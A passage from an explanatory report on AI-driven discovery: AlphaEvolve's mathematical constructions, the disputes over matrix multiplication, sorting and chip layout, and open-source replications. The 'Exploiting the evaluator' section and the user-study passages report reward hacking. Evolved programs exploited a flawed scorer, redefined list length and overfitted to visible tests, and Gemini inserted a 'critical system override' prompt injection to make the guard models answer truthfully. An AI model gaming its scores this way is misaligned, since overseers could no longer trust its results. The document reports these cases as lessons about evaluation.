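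The best argument for taking the results seriously, however, is that they save engineers' time. A laboratory that can tune a kernel in days can try more ideas than one that needs months. Every new chip needs new kernels, and so do many new model designs. Researchers may drop a promising design because it runs slowly without good kernels, before they find out how good it is. Fast automatic tuning would let them test such designs fairly, and one good design could be worth far more than a 1 per cent saving in training time.

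A later study, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for this. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up kernels for a kind of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. In 24 hours on 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve cut the time for one key operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two others became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. Experts had written the original code, but it had probably received much less attention than the kernels that train Gemini, which may explain the larger gains. Kernels for a new chip or model design have probably received little attention too, so AlphaEvolve might help most with the code that new research needs.

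Just as the 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent overall, the saving in people's work depends on how much of that work is kernel tuning. If tuning makes up 5 per cent of the effort of developing a new model, then doing it instantly saves 5 per cent of the effort. The saving in calendar time could be larger or smaller, depending on whether everyone else is waiting for the kernels. Google has not published tuning's share of the effort, so the value of cutting it from months to days is uncertain.

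Kernel tuning also still involves some human work. In the encryption study, a programmer reviewed AlphaEvolve's best code before adding it to Google's library. Gorantala and colleagues would like software to do this review by proving that the old and new code always give the same result, but they describe that as an unsolved research problem.

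## What AlphaEvolve found on open mathematical problems

Many open problems in mathematics are construction problems, where the goal is to find the best possible object by some measure, such as the tightest packing of a shape or the largest set of points that avoids a pattern. They suit AlphaEvolve because a program can usually score a proposed object exactly, even when finding it was hard.

### The kissing number

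The kissing number, which also featured in the tests of AlphaEvolve's design, is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, just as six pennies fit snugly around a seventh (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In three dimensions it is 12, as Isaac Newton thought in 1694, though David Gregory suspected 13. According to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

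In every other dimension, mathematicians have only a lower bound and an upper bound. Finding a valid arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in that dimension is at least 593. Proving an upper bound requires ruling out every larger arrangement, which a search for examples can't do.

Georgiev and colleagues scored each arrangement by how much its outer spheres overlap. AlphaEvolve proposes a fixed number of directions, and the evaluator places a sphere of radius 1 in each direction, with its centre at distance 2 from the centre of the middle sphere, so that the two touch. Two outer spheres overlap if the distance d between their centres is less than 2, and each overlapping pair adds 2 − d to the total penalty. A total of zero means the arrangement is valid. Because computers round numbers, the search often only gets very close to zero, but a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small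 enough for the mathematicians to prove that an exact solution exists.

In 11 dimensions, Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University in Finland had found an arrangement of 592 spheres, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found one of 593. AlphaEvolve did not beat Ganzhinov's lower bounds of 510 in 10 dimensions and 1,932 in 14. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* presents this as a human win over AI. AI agents collaborating on EinsteinArena have since reached 604 in 11 dimensions, the latest figure in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026). The upper bound that Georgiev and colleagues list is 868, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

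### The first trial

Novikov and colleagues report in the white paper that they tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems, starting each from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of the problems, beat it on about 20 per cent, and fell short on the remaining 5 per cent or so.

These figures don't measure how well AlphaEvolve would do on a typical open problem, because the team chose problems that suited it. Most of the discoveries were on problems suggested by Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, two outside mathematicians who also advised on how to set them up.

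A match is also hard to interpret. The kissing number in eight dimensions is exactly 240, so no search can beat it. For many other problems, nobody has proved that the known construction is the best, but Novikov and colleagues think it probably is. A match on such a problem shows that the search works, but not whether it could beat an expert on a problem where a better construction exists.

The improvements varied a lot in size. AlphaEvolve reduced the side of the smallest known hexagon that holds 12 hexagons of side 1 from 4 to 3.942. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, it lowered the upper bound only from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The 20 per cent figure includes both results, as well as the kissing number result, which was an improvement in a single dimension.

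### The larger study

Tao and Gómez-Serrano also co-authored the study by Georgiev and colleagues, which covers 67 problems. It is more informative than the first trial because it includes every problem the group tried, even briefly, along with the failures. Some of the problems had known answers, which made them useful as tests.

The group used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, the approach described earlier, each program looks for the best object of a particular size. In generalizer mode, a program must build a good object for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many values of n. The second mode is harder, but a construction that works for every n can become a theorem. The group got better general constructions by showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n, perhaps because simple patterns are easier to spot in small cases.

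One of the clearest successes in search mode was on the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. An earlier team had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but many months of attempts had failed. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days. The mathematicians helped by telling it that the best set was probably almost symmetrical, with axes perhaps slightly off centre and most points near the edge.

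AlphaEvolve also improved on earlier results for a version of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

A short run can understate what AlphaEvolve can do. For one inequality, the aim was to raise a constant that can't exceed 1, and a short experiment raised it from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two mathematicians then independently reached 0.9016 using gradient-based methods. When Georgiev's group ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it found similar methods and eventually reached 0.961.

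AlphaEvolve produced some of its most useful results without setting records. In one case, the mathematicians thought they knew the complete answer to a question about polynomials and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The search pointed to a slightly different answer, and they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

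In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction for Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and added their own ideas, and the result beat the best known construction. Tao wrote a separate paper on it. For the related Kakeya sets, two other Google DeepMind systems, Deep Think and AlphaProof, turned one of AlphaEvolve's constructions into a machine-checked proof.

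### Where the search fell short

The failures are easiest to judge when mathematicians already know a better answer. In one such problem, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running total stays between −2 and 2, even if we add up only every second term, every third term and so on. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 before progress slowed, and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences.

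AlphaEvolve also found no counterexample to several well-known conjectures, including those of Sendov, Crouzeix and Sidorenko. This could be because the conjectures are true. But the ±1 problem is a reason not to treat a failed search as much evidence for a conjecture, since a sequence existed that was far better than any AlphaEvolve found.

Good results at one size can also mislead, because an exact score on the cases tested does not prove a result for all cases. On a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat a known growth rate in examples based on prime numbers of around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage would disappear for much larger numbers.

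### Exploiting the evaluator

The evaluator can be wrong even for the cases it tests. Georgiev and colleagues found an example in a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and links. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triangles, t, in a graph that contains a given share, ρ, of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards.

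AlphaEvolve had to find this curve by proposing 100 graphs, each of which gave a point (ρ, t). The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. The measured area soon fell below the area under the true curve, which should have been impossible. This happened because a straight line between two points on an upward-bulging arc runs below the arc, through values that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible. The group replaced the lines with a bound that holds for all graphs, and the search then converged on the right curve.

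The mathematicians caught this mistake because they knew the right answer, but on an open problem the same kind of error could look like a new record.

In a stranger case, the evolved programs could put questions to a language model. The task was a logic puzzle with three guards, one who always lies, one who always tells the truth and one whose honesty depends on the question. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions and then had to open one of three doors, the best of which hid $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap language models playing the guards made mistakes on the convoluted questions.

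AlphaEvolve first tried clearer wording. Then Gemini proposed prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. The final program sent the guards a message claiming that a "critical system override" was in effect and that they had to tell the truth, and it earned the full $110. Nobody had asked for this trick, but the evaluator scored programs only on the money they earned. The same could happen in AI development wherever a score depends on another model's answers.

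### How much the people contributed

AlphaEvolve often needed expert help to do well. Georgiev and colleagues measured the effect of one hint on a version of the Nikodym problem where the goal is to find small sets. Without help, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q of the space's q² points. The group then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000. Researchers can't be sure that such a hint is true when the problem is truly open.

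AlphaEvolve needed more than a hint to improve the bound for difference bases, which are small sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a long range. It couldn't beat the best known bound of 2.6571 until the mathematicians gave it correct code for a classical construction. It then lowered the bound to 2.6390.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of people using AlphaEvolve, gives a better idea of the daily work. Google DeepMind gave 11 outside mathematicians access for three months, and they ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each. They needed so many partly because they rarely stated a problem correctly the first time. An AI assistant wrote the starting program and the evaluator from a plain-English description, and the mathematician tested and corrected both before starting a long run.

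One user wanted to find the smallest number of flat slices that cut every edge of a shape. The search got stuck because the score did not reward partial progress. The user considered rewarding arrangements that cut most of the edges, but warned that one cutting 99 per cent of them might look very different from one cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but would still favour complete ones. Choosing such a score requires understanding both the mathematics and how AlphaEvolve behaves.

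Users also had to close loopholes. One mathematician said that when the search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. One program redefined list length to get a better score. A second AI assistant looked for common loopholes before each run, but new ones still appeared.

AlphaEvolve's best programs could be over 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians interpreted the results mostly by looking at score charts, pictures and the constructed objects. They tried to work out whether a good result came from luck or from an idea they could use elsewhere. This work led to several published papers.

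The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much time AlphaEvolve saved. Google DeepMind employees wrote it, and the participants could ask the development team for help and had no strict limits on computing. Still, some participants rarely wrote code and said they would not have got far without the assistant. The study suggests that AI may speed up science in the near term mainly by making ideas easier to try, which seems plausible for problems like these.

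### Later results

In the May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of people that guarantees either a group of a given size who all know each other or a group of a given size who are all strangers. If five people sit in a circle and each knows only their two neighbours, no three all know each other and no three are all strangers, so the Ramsey number for two groups of three is at least six. In larger cases too, a single network that contains neither kind of group proves a lower bound.

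The update also mentions better lower bounds for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. This probably refers to work by Nagda and colleagues, which Georgiev's group describes as new results on hardness of approximation for that problem and for one about dividing up a network. For the travelling salesman problem, such a result shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient program can always find a tour within a certain factor of the shortest. The proofs often rely on small structures whose properties a program can check, and AlphaEvolve can search for these, though a structure alone doesn't prove the result. The update doesn't give the new bounds or name anyone who checked them.

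Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas took too much time. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. The results fit this view. AlphaEvolve is a low-effort way to search widely when candidate solutions can be scored exactly, although people still chose the problems. The group suggests that it could help with that choice too. Mathematicians could run it on a large class of problems and label the ones it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard", which would show them where new ideas are most needed.

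## What outside researchers found when they checked the algorithm claims

Google has also used AI to find algorithms for multiplying matrices, sorting short lists and laying out chips. Outside researchers have checked this work more closely than the savings in Google's data centres, because most of the results are public. Their criticisms often mix up whether a result is correct, whether it is new, and whether the AI method was responsible for it. Each question needs its own evidence, because an algorithm can be correct and new even if a much simpler method would also have found it.

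### Why fewer multiplications matter

Each entry in the product of two 2 × 2 matrices is a sum of two products. The top-right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. There are four entries, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is the top-right entry, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. That alone saves no multiplications, but the method also uses p in the bottom-right entry and q in the top-left one. Reusing products this way brings the total down to seven.

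Strassen's method needs extra additions, so it helps only with large matrices. A computer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply the method to the blocks as if they were single numbers, and then apply it again inside each block. Multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so saving a multiplication outweighs the extra additions. Two rounds multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the method until the blocks are single numbers takes 13.8 billion multiplications instead of 68.7 billion. Repeating a 4 × 4 method that uses 48 multiplications would take 12.2 billion, about 12 per cent fewer than Strassen's.

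*Substitution and quotient of the isotropy group action* (2026) describes a 48-multiplication method as a solution to 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns. Finding a solution is hard, but a computer can quickly test whether a proposed one satisfies all the equations. The arguments have therefore been about novelty, usefulness and credit, not correctness.

### AlphaTensor and a simpler rival

AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues presented in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), treated finding an algorithm as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that describes what remains to be calculated. Each move adds one multiplication to the algorithm and subtracts its contribution from the table, and the player aims to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. For 4 × 4 matrices, the player has more than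 10³³ possible moves at each turn. AlphaTensor chose among them with a neural network and a search, much as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

AlphaTensor found a 4 × 4 method with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in this arithmetic, so terms can cancel that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. The 47-multiplication method is therefore no use for training a neural network. AlphaTensor also improved some methods for ordinary arithmetic. For instance, it cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

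Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University in Linz improved on one of AlphaTensor's records within days. AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96, and they reduced it to 95. They then described a general search method, the flip graph, which needs no neural network.

*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) describes a flip, which rewrites two products that share a factor. Suppose a method adds x·y to entry P of the answer and x·z to entry Q. It could instead add x·y to both entries and x·(z − y) to Q. Entry Q still receives x·z in total, so the answer is the same, and the method still uses two multiplications. But after many random flips, two products may share both factors, and the program can then merge them and save a multiplication.

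This simple idea has worked well. By early 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole had used a version of it to multiply 5 × 5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 93 multiplications, a count that AlphaEvolve later matched. An open-source program in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) lowered the count for 79 sizes, including to 115 for multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 10 matrix.

AlphaTensor therefore found new results, but researchers could find similar ones without it. It may still have contributed to later progress, since its records gave other researchers a target and drew attention to the problem.

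### The 48-multiplication result

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method for such matrices.

Critics soon pointed out that Abraham Waksman had published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970. It builds on a trick that Shmuel Winograd had published two years earlier:

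x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right side has three multiplications and the left has two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so a computer can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4 × 4 matrices, Winograd's trick takes 32 multiplications for the brackets, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48. Waksman reduced this to 46. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025), a more recent search for methods of this kind, also gives 46 for the 4 × 4 case.

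Multiplying out the brackets produces y₂x₂, but the answer needs x₂y₂. These are equal if x₂ and y₂ are numbers, but usually not if they are blocks, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. Winograd's and Waksman's methods therefore can't be applied recursively, while Strassen's can. The white paper correctly makes this point in reply, and recursion is the use that matters most for large matrices. But any claim that nobody had ever multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications is wrong.

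A less famous result challenges AlphaEvolve's priority more seriously. In November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve launch, Igor Kaporin published complex solutions to the same kind of equations, found with a standard numerical method called nonlinear least squares. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, credit him with announcing a similar result. They also report that *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) found that Kaporin's multiplication method is not AlphaEvolve's in another form. AlphaEvolve's particular method was therefore new, but Kaporin seems to have reached 48 multiplications first.

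Dumas and colleagues also removed the need for complex numbers, about a month after the launch. They used the fact that a method for multiplying any two matrices A and B can be turned into another with different coefficients but the same number of multiplications. The new method uses three invertible matrices, U, V and W, and multiplies UAV⁻¹ by VBW⁻¹. The V⁻¹ and V cancel, so the result is U(AB)W⁻¹, and undoing U and W gives AB. The team studied the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method until they found a transformation that turned all its complex coefficients into ordinary fractions. The same approach worked for AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, which uses 63 multiplications where the previous record was 66.

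This made the result stronger than the one Google had announced, since most computing uses ordinary numbers. Kaporin's method can't be rewritten this way, according to Moran and colleagues, so AlphaEvolve's is the more useful of the two. *Substitution and quotient of the isotropy group action* derives from the version with fractions a continuous family of 48-multiplication methods that are not equivalent to one another.

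Flip-graph searches have also matched records that previously required fractional coefficients. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) gives a method for multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 matrix with 96 multiplications, the same number as using a 48-multiplication method twice. The method uses only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, which are easier for hardware to handle than fractions.

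### Does any of it run faster?

DeepMind also used AlphaTensor to search for methods that run fast on particular chips, by rewarding shorter running times instead of fewer multiplications. In DeepMind's own tests on an Nvidia V100 GPU and a second-generation TPU, the best methods multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than the standard methods. Strassen's method also achieved part of that gain, and both chips are now old.

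There is less evidence for the 48-multiplication method. Dumas and colleagues wrote that a practical version would still need carefully ordered steps to limit extra memory use. Otherwise, the time spent moving data could easily outweigh the benefit of the saved multiplication. Their later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), measures rounding errors, not speed. Their new version was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods they tested, but it needs more additions.

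By a rough count, a single use can bring only a small benefit. Two rounds of the leanest version of Strassen's method take 49 block multiplications and 165 block additions. The leanest 48-multiplication version that Dumas and colleagues describe takes 230 additions and other simple steps. Using it once therefore saves one multiplication in 49, or 2 per cent, but requires about 65 extra additions. If the blocks have m rows and columns, a multiplication takes about 2m³ operations and an addition takes m², so in theory the total number of operations falls once m is above about 33. On a real AI chip, the blocks would probably have to be much larger, because these chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices and additions tie up memory.

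The faster training kernel described earlier does not depend on the 48-multiplication method either. For now, the method seems to be a real advance in mathematics with little practical effect on building AI.

### AlphaDev and the sorting routines

AlphaDev's results reached everyday software more quickly. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues presented the system in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). AlphaDev treated programming as a game like AlphaTensor's, where each move adds an assembly instruction, one of the basic commands a processor carries out. The reward depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it was.

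AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the version it was compared with. For five items it saved four instructions out of 46, and for four items it saved none. The saving for three items comes from a step where the older code finds the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so finding the smaller of A and B is enough.

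These tiny routines matter because programs that sort long lists call them constantly. The maintainers of libc++, a widely used standard library for the programming language C++, accepted new routines based on AlphaDev's work. Google DeepMind said the new routines were up to 70 per cent faster for short lists and about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

Removing one instruction in 18 can't make a routine 70 per cent faster. Much of the gain probably came from replacing the branches in the library's old code with instructions that take the same path every time, a technique programmers already knew. Processors predict which way a branch will go, and a wrong prediction wastes time.

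Nobody seriously disputes that the routines are correct. Three items can be in only 13 orders, counting ties, so anyone can test them all. The dispute is about how impressive the discovery was. Cassio Neri, a programmer, published a reply titled *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023). Dimitris Papailiopoulos of the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed GPT-4 the older code, and with a little prompting it suggested removing the same instruction.

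Both objections came after the announcement, when people knew there was something to find. Experts had left that part of the library alone for about a decade. Still, the objections suggest that a compute-intensive search wasn't necessary, and that the routines had gone unchanged so long partly because few people had tried to shorten them. AI could be useful for this sort of neglected work, even if each improvement is easy.

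### The dispute over AlphaChip

The argument over AlphaChip is harder to settle because outsiders can't examine the main result. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). The system places a chip's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid. Another program then places the much smaller parts. The system learns from a score that combines estimates of wire length, congestion and density. According to the paper, it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all the key measures, and Google used it in designing a TPU. This would be an early example of AI improving the hardware that AI runs on.

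The paper's main tests used TPU blocks, which are Google's trade secrets and were not included when Google later released code. Andrew Kahng of the University of California San Diego and colleagues therefore rebuilt the missing parts of the code and tested the method on public designs, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes, keeps the good ones and occasionally accepts a bad one. Simulated annealing usually got better scores than Google's method, and the commercial software usually produced better layouts. Kahng's group also found that Google's code started from positions computed by a commercial tool and did worse without them.

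Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design software, went further in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and methods needed to reproduce it, and compared the system with weak alternatives. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design tools. His employer's interest is relevant, though it doesn't make the criticisms wrong. Google's interest in defending its own work is relevant too.

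Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). Their main objection was that Kahng's group had not pre-trained AlphaChip, which is supposed to learn from many earlier blocks before it is given a new one. They also said the group had used about a twentieth as many machines to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip.

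These objections are serious, because a learning system that has not trained on earlier examples may do much worse than one that has. However, Google had not released a pre-trained model when Kahng's group ran the tests, although its code allowed others to train one. A method that needs far more computing to beat simulated annealing is also less impressive than one that beats it with the same amount. Chip companies would want to know both the quality of a layout and the cost of producing it.

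*Nature* added a warning to the paper in 2023 while it investigated, and Kahng retracted a favourable commentary that had appeared alongside the original. In September 2024 the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's team, which stressed the importance of pre-training. Google also released a model that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. *Nature* did not retract the paper, but that decision does not amount to an independent replication of the results.

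Google has continued to use AlphaChip. In 2024 it reported that the system had laid out 10 blocks of the v5e, a TPU model, and 25 blocks of Trillium, a later one. Compared with human experts' layouts, the wires were 3.2 per cent shorter on average in the v5e and 6.2 per cent shorter in Trillium. Google has built the chips, which is good evidence that the layouts work, but this doesn't show whether simulated annealing or commercial software would have done as well with the same time and computing. A fair test would give every method the same large amount of both, use modern designs that anyone can inspect, and let AlphaChip pre-train first.

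### Copies of AlphaEvolve

Google has not published AlphaEvolve's code, but the white paper describes the method well enough for others to build similar systems. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source version, in 2025. It keeps an archive of varied programs, much as AlphaEvolve does, and researchers often use it as a baseline. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, followed with ShinkaEvolve, which tries to find good programs with fewer calls to language models. It rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which model to use for the next edit. One of its runs on a circle-packing problem tested 150 programs and cost about $12.

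Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, tested another open-source system, CodeEvolve, on nine of the problems that Google had used. It matched AlphaEvolve's published result on one and beat it on four by tiny margins. For example, in the problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, CodeEvolve raised the sum from 2.63586 to 2.63598. AlphaEvolve stayed ahead on the other four problems, sometimes by a lot. On the inequality where a long AlphaEvolve run had reached 0.961, CodeEvolve reached only 0.881.

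CodeEvolve did much of this with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model that anyone can download. On the 26-circle problem, it overtook AlphaEvolve after about 900 calls, costing about $6. A pair of Gemini 2.5 models needed only about 400 calls but cost about $35. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found inside Google that a cheap model was often better value when each test was quick.

These replications show that AlphaEvolve's general approach works outside Google and does not depend on Gemini. They are weaker evidence that a cheap system could have made the original discoveries, because the later teams knew that better answers existed, roughly how good they were, and which problems suited the method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem states the best known score and suggests placing larger circles in the middle.

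### Can a simpler search do as well?

Gideoni and colleagues measured how much such hints matter. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with the standard prompt, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem. The researchers therefore gave every method the same plain prompts when comparing ShinkaEvolve with two very simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems.

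One simple method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other has the model write a batch of programs, gives it a random selection of those that ran without errors, and has it write another batch. Unlike an evolutionary system, neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. The second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four.

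These are the scores on five of the nine problems:

| Problem | Better score is | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Random earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
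| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The kissing number result counts against the claim that anyone could reproduce AlphaEvolve for $20. None of the cheap searches got close to 593, or even to the earlier human record. Google probably spent far more and gave its system more expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, so luck could have changed some of the rankings.

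In their most interesting experiment, the researchers kept the same search methods but changed the problem. On the uncertainty inequality, the earlier record was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three of the other methods had improved it to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem themselves so that the programs could search a wider class of functions. For the same $20, all three of the methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

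Assumpção and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the search itself. CodeEvolve did worse when they removed its main features. On a problem with 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve, and with 26 circles, a simpler evolutionary search needed more than twice as many tests to catch up. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. A weaker model like Qwen3-Coder-30B may depend more on the system around it than Gemini 2.5 Pro does. Designers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than its rivals. Saying more would require a study that varies both the model and the search. Gideoni and colleagues do mention that Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found a very simple search competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs.

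### What happens during a search

A final score doesn't show how a system reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program in 121 runs of four open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, used five language models and lasted 100 steps each.

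In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The edits most likely to raise the score brought in an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed the program's overall structure. But the most common kind of edit adjusted numbers, such as a step size or the number of attempts.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary tuning could do that last job. They took programs from partway through the mathematical runs, froze their structure, and used a standard statistical method to adjust the numbers, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program was at least as good as the best one the full run had produced. The language model had written the programs that the researchers tuned, but the results suggest that its main contribution often came early and that a cheaper tool could have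 replaced many of the later steps.

Pelleriti and colleagues also replayed 36 breakthroughs by giving a model the same prompt ten times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but in the median case they recovered 76 per cent of its score. The prompt and the model seem to matter more than one lucky edit. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, and longer runs with stronger models might produce different results.

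The researchers also rescored the programs for the contest problems on hidden tests that the systems had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning they had improved on the visible tests without getting better at the task. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost about as many even though its visible score had gone up.

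Gideoni and colleagues found a similar problem in a task much closer to AI development. Using questions from a mathematics competition, they compared systems that design "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. Every automatically designed scaffold scored more than 10 percentage points lower on new questions than on the questions used to design it. On the new questions, all of them also did worse than a scaffold that a person could write in minutes, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

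The main cause was noise. A language model gives different answers on different attempts, so a mediocre scaffold can look excellent in a short test, and a search that tries dozens of scaffolds will tend to pick the luckiest. To measure accuracy to within about half a percentage point, the researchers would have had to repeat each question more than 60 times, at over 20 times the cost of the usual test. Retesting only the most promising scaffolds was cheaper. With this retesting, even the method of asking for independent programs found one that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

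Tests of matrix multiplication methods have no such noise, because a method either satisfies all the equations or it doesn't. Many experiments in AI research are more like the scaffold test, with small improvements and variable results, so better tests could matter as much as better search in that field.

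## Machine-checked proofs and olympiad results

Formal proof gives an AI system a kind of score that most AI development lacks. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems. The checker either accepts or rejects a proof, with the same result every time, and an accepted proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. DeepMind had used the exact rules of Go to train AlphaGo Zero, and Lean offered exact rules for mathematics. A system can try to prove millions of statements and train on the proofs that pass, without anyone having to read them.

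### How AlphaProof learns from its own proofs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, its system for proving theorems in Lean, in July 2024. It published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

The team first needed problems for AlphaProof to practise on, because people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. It trained a Gemini model to translate problems into Lean. According to Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, this produced about 80 million formal statements from roughly a million problems. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can learn from by proving or disproving it.

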